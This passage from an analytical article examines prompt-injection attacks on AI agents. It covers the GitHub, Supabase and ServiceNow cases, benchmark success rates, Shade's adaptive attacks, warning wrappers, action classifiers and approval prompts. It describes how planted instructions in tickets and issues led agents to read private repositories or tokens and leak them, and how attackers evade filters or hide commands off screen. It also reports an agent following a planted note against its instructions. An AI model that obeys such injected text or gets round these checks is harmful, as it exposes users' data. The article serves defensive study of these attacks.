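The agent in the GitHub case ran on Claude 4 Opus, and Invariant Labs stressed that this new and carefully trained model still fell for a fairly simple injection. Later models do much better. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, worked with British and American government institutes to build a benchmark of 37 scenarios from the contest entries, and kept 1,804 attacks that had worked on many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the probability that an attacker finds at least one working attack within a set number of attempts.

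*FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 test by the AI security vendor PromptArmor, uses longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy.

| Model | Tester | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | 15 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan | 15 | 9.2% |
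| Most models from other companies | Gray Swan | 15 | 24% to 53% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor | 5 | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor | 5 | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor | 5 | 10.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | PromptArmor | 5 | 91.4% |

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol is 97.13% robust to indirect injection, or about one failure in 35, and 99.99% robust to direct attacks.

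These rates depend heavily on the attacks in the test. Claude Fable 5.2 did worse in PromptArmor's test than its predecessor did in Gray Swan's, although PromptArmor allowed fewer attempts. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that its rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September its rate was 4.8%, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

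The three cases most resemble Gray Swan's tool-use scenarios, in which no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts. This is good evidence that training would have helped. But the security company Reco reports that Claude Fable 5, another 2026 model, followed a note planted in a sales record and looked up a different company's deals, even though its instructions said to treat text in records as data and never obey it. As in the Supabase case, the user had not asked for the lookup.

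A model also can't learn from training what a particular owner wants. Invariant Labs argues that training "cannot anticipate the specific security requirements of every deployment scenario". In the GitHub case, Claude had to judge which requests in the issues the owner would want carried out.

### What a 2% success rate means for a persistent attacker

Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves its messages by trial and error. Anthropic reports that Shade made 200 attempts to attack Fable 5.1 in each of 40 coding scenarios. The model ran with a filter that scans what it reads, and 2.05% of the attempts succeeded.

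That is about 164 successes in 8,000 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a scenario would be

1 − (1 − 0.0205)²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%,

and Shade would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios. It actually broke 18. The successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios, where they made up 164 of 3,600 attempts, or about 4.6%. If those 18 scenarios were equally weak, an attacker facing one of them would have had an even chance of success after 15 attempts and a 90% chance after 50.

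The average therefore overstates the risk in the 22 scenarios where even 200 attempts weren't enough. It understates the risk in the other 18, where a persistent attacker would probably have succeeded even though most individual attempts failed.

Anthropic points out that this test favours the attacker. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. The owner of pacman would probably have noticed 50 strange issues. But an attacker can send one message to many targets. At a success rate of 0.1%, a message that reaches 1,000 agents should work about once.

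The coding results are limited evidence about Fable 5.1 itself, because a separate safeguard against misuse for hacking passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic ran the test without the injection filter, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The combined figure is still the relevant one for users, because they get the same combination of models.

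Repeating an attack has become less effective in some settings. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th when the model operated a computer through its screen. In September's computer-use test, Shade's attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only two of 14 scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each.

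Attackers improve too. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for coding, and it broke 38 of the 40 scenarios when the filter was off. Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a realistic threat. Research generally finds that attackers who adapt to a defence do much better than tests against a fixed list of known attacks would suggest. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

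### Supabase's warnings

Supabase's first defence was to have its server wrap query results in warnings for the model to read. The engineer gregnr wrote on Hacker News in July 2025 that Supabase had also tested less capable models, such as Claude Haiku 3.5, and that the published attacks had stopped working. In September, however, Supabase wrote that the warnings and its experiments with classifiers (models that look for dangerous content) "reduced risk but did not eliminate it".

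Both statements can be true, because the first is about a few known messages and the second is about every message anyone might write. An attacker whose message stops working can reword it. Supabase's server is open source, so the attacker can also read the exact warning and test new wording against it.

Tests leave some doubt even about a known message, because a model may respond differently each time. If a model resists the same message 20 times in a row, the message could still succeed up to 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. Gregnr didn't say how many times Supabase had run its tests.

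Several Hacker News commenters doubted that a warning could ever serve as a security boundary. One compared relying on a warning to cleaning up a stranger's JavaScript and then running it with the eval function. Another wondered how to tell a security team that the best available protection was "asking an LLM nicely" not to expose users' secrets.

A third commenter, TeMPOraL, thought the critics were asking for something impossible. Someone had argued that a person told to type up a page would type it even if it included an instruction to throw the page away. In reply, TeMPOraL gave the example of a page with a message that people were badly hurt and trapped in a laboratory, and a request to call 911. TeMPOraL argued that a good typist would stop typing and call, so people also act on instructions they find in data, and are sometimes right to do so.

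The argument holds for general assistants but not for the Supabase agent. A developer who asks for a list of tickets loses almost nothing if the agent ignores every instruction in them. A strict warning therefore suits that task much better than one that requires acting on bug reports.

### ServiceNow's injection protection

ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on when Costello's attack succeeded. AppOmni doesn't explain how it works. The protection may have scanned the ticket's description and found nothing wrong, or checked only what users typed to the agent.

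The message would have been hard for a filter to recognise. It didn't mention anything secret or tell the agent to ignore its instructions, and it presented the copying as part of the job. Genuine tickets also contain conditions and refer to other tickets by number, so a filter strict enough to block this message might block many of them.

AppOmni concludes that secure configuration is sometimes more effective than protections built into an agent's prompts, and its test supports the point.

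### Checking actions instead of text

A filter can also examine what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system with two checks. The first scans the results of tool calls and adds a warning for the agent when something looks like an injection. This resembles Supabase's wrapper, except that the warning appears only with suspicious text. The second is a classifier that evaluates risky actions before they run and can block them.

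The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. An attacker's text therefore can't reach it directly, and a hijacked agent's explanations can't affect its decision. In the Supabase case, such a classifier would have received a request for a list of tickets followed by a query for integration_tokens. In the GitHub case, it would have received a request about pacman followed by calls to read private repositories. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now also checks whether a pull request would go to a public repository.

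In tests reported when auto mode was new, the classifier let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. The GitHub request could lead to the same mistake, because "address them" could seem to cover any instruction in the issues.

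A classifier can also miss an attack when one agent delegates a task to another. If it monitors only the second agent, the task looks like a user's request, so the second agent's actions seem authorised. In Costello's attack, the record-management agent would have appeared to be following instructions. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when an agent hands over a task, while it can still compare the task with the person's request.

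Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with 72 injection scenarios, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in OpenAI's Codex with a similar automatic reviewer. The result is encouraging, but the attackers had refined their messages against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to auto mode.

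Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closer to an adaptive test. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and reported the successful ones to Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The strengthened classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't limited to the reported examples.

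A filter that only scans what the model reads made the stronger version of Shade succeed less often but rarely stopped it completely. In Anthropic's tests against Fable 5.1, the filter cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%. Within 200 attempts per scenario, Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filter.

### What an approval request would have shown

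Claude Desktop asked the user for approval before every tool call by default, while ServiceNow's approval setting is separate for each tool. An agent uses an autonomous tool without asking, but waits for the user's approval before using a supervised one. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for any tool that can send email or create, read, update or delete records.

One system property can cancel this protection. If an administrator sets sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override to "true", any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously. Suppose an agent has an autonomous tool for looking up tickets and a supervised one for sending email. With the property on, the agent sends email without asking for approval, although the email tool is still set to "supervised". The property is off by default.

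Someone who read every request carefully could have stopped all three attacks, though some of the calls were easier to recognise as harmful than others:

| | The user's task | Harmful calls to approve | Was the problem recognisable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Address the issues in pacman | Read private repositories; open a pull request | Yes, from the repository names. The pull request looked normal unless the owner read its text. |
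| Supabase | List the latest support tickets | Read integration_tokens; insert the keys into a ticket | Yes, if the developer read the SQL. Listing tickets requires neither step. |
| ServiceNow | Categorise INC0000002 | Read INC0000001; change the description of INC0000002 | Less easily. Staff often consult other tickets, and the change was to the ticket in hand. |

AppOmni suggests comparing the original task with the tools the agent uses. This would have exposed the ServiceNow attack, because categorising a ticket doesn't involve rewriting its description. But the administrator would have had to know this and notice that a request about the right ticket was for the wrong kind of change.

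The approval request must also show the whole call. Supabase advises users to check that nothing is hidden off screen, and calls such hiding a visibility attack. For example, a planted message could ask the agent to put a long, harmless comment before the part of the SQL that reads the keys. Supabase also warns against choosing "Always Approve" and predicts that users will tire of approval requests.

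### How often people refuse

Users seem to tire of permission requests. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of them, and 97% in its August 2026 figures. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are for safe, routine commands. But Anthropic also found that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

A controlled study gives more direct evidence. Anthropic paid for 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

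Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those, and they rejected only six that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, so adding human approval to the classifier would have made almost no difference in this study.

These numbers call for caution because Anthropic was comparing its own product with the method it wanted to replace. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have paid less attention than a developer with customers' data at stake. On the other hand, the study used clearly dangerous commands, and a request to read one more repository or ticket looks much milder.

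As a rough illustration, suppose the owner of pacman had the testers' 13.6% chance of catching each of two harmful calls, independently of the other. The chance of catching at least one, and so stopping the attack, would be 1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%. If the chance per call fell to 5% after a long session, the result would be about 10%.

Anthropic has started to replace approval prompts with auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

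People object more often when an agent asks about something larger. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The 39% suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch attacks, because some of them probably just preferred another approach. The owner of pacman might have answered more carefully if the agent had asked only whether to publish this text in a public repository, instead of asking about every file.
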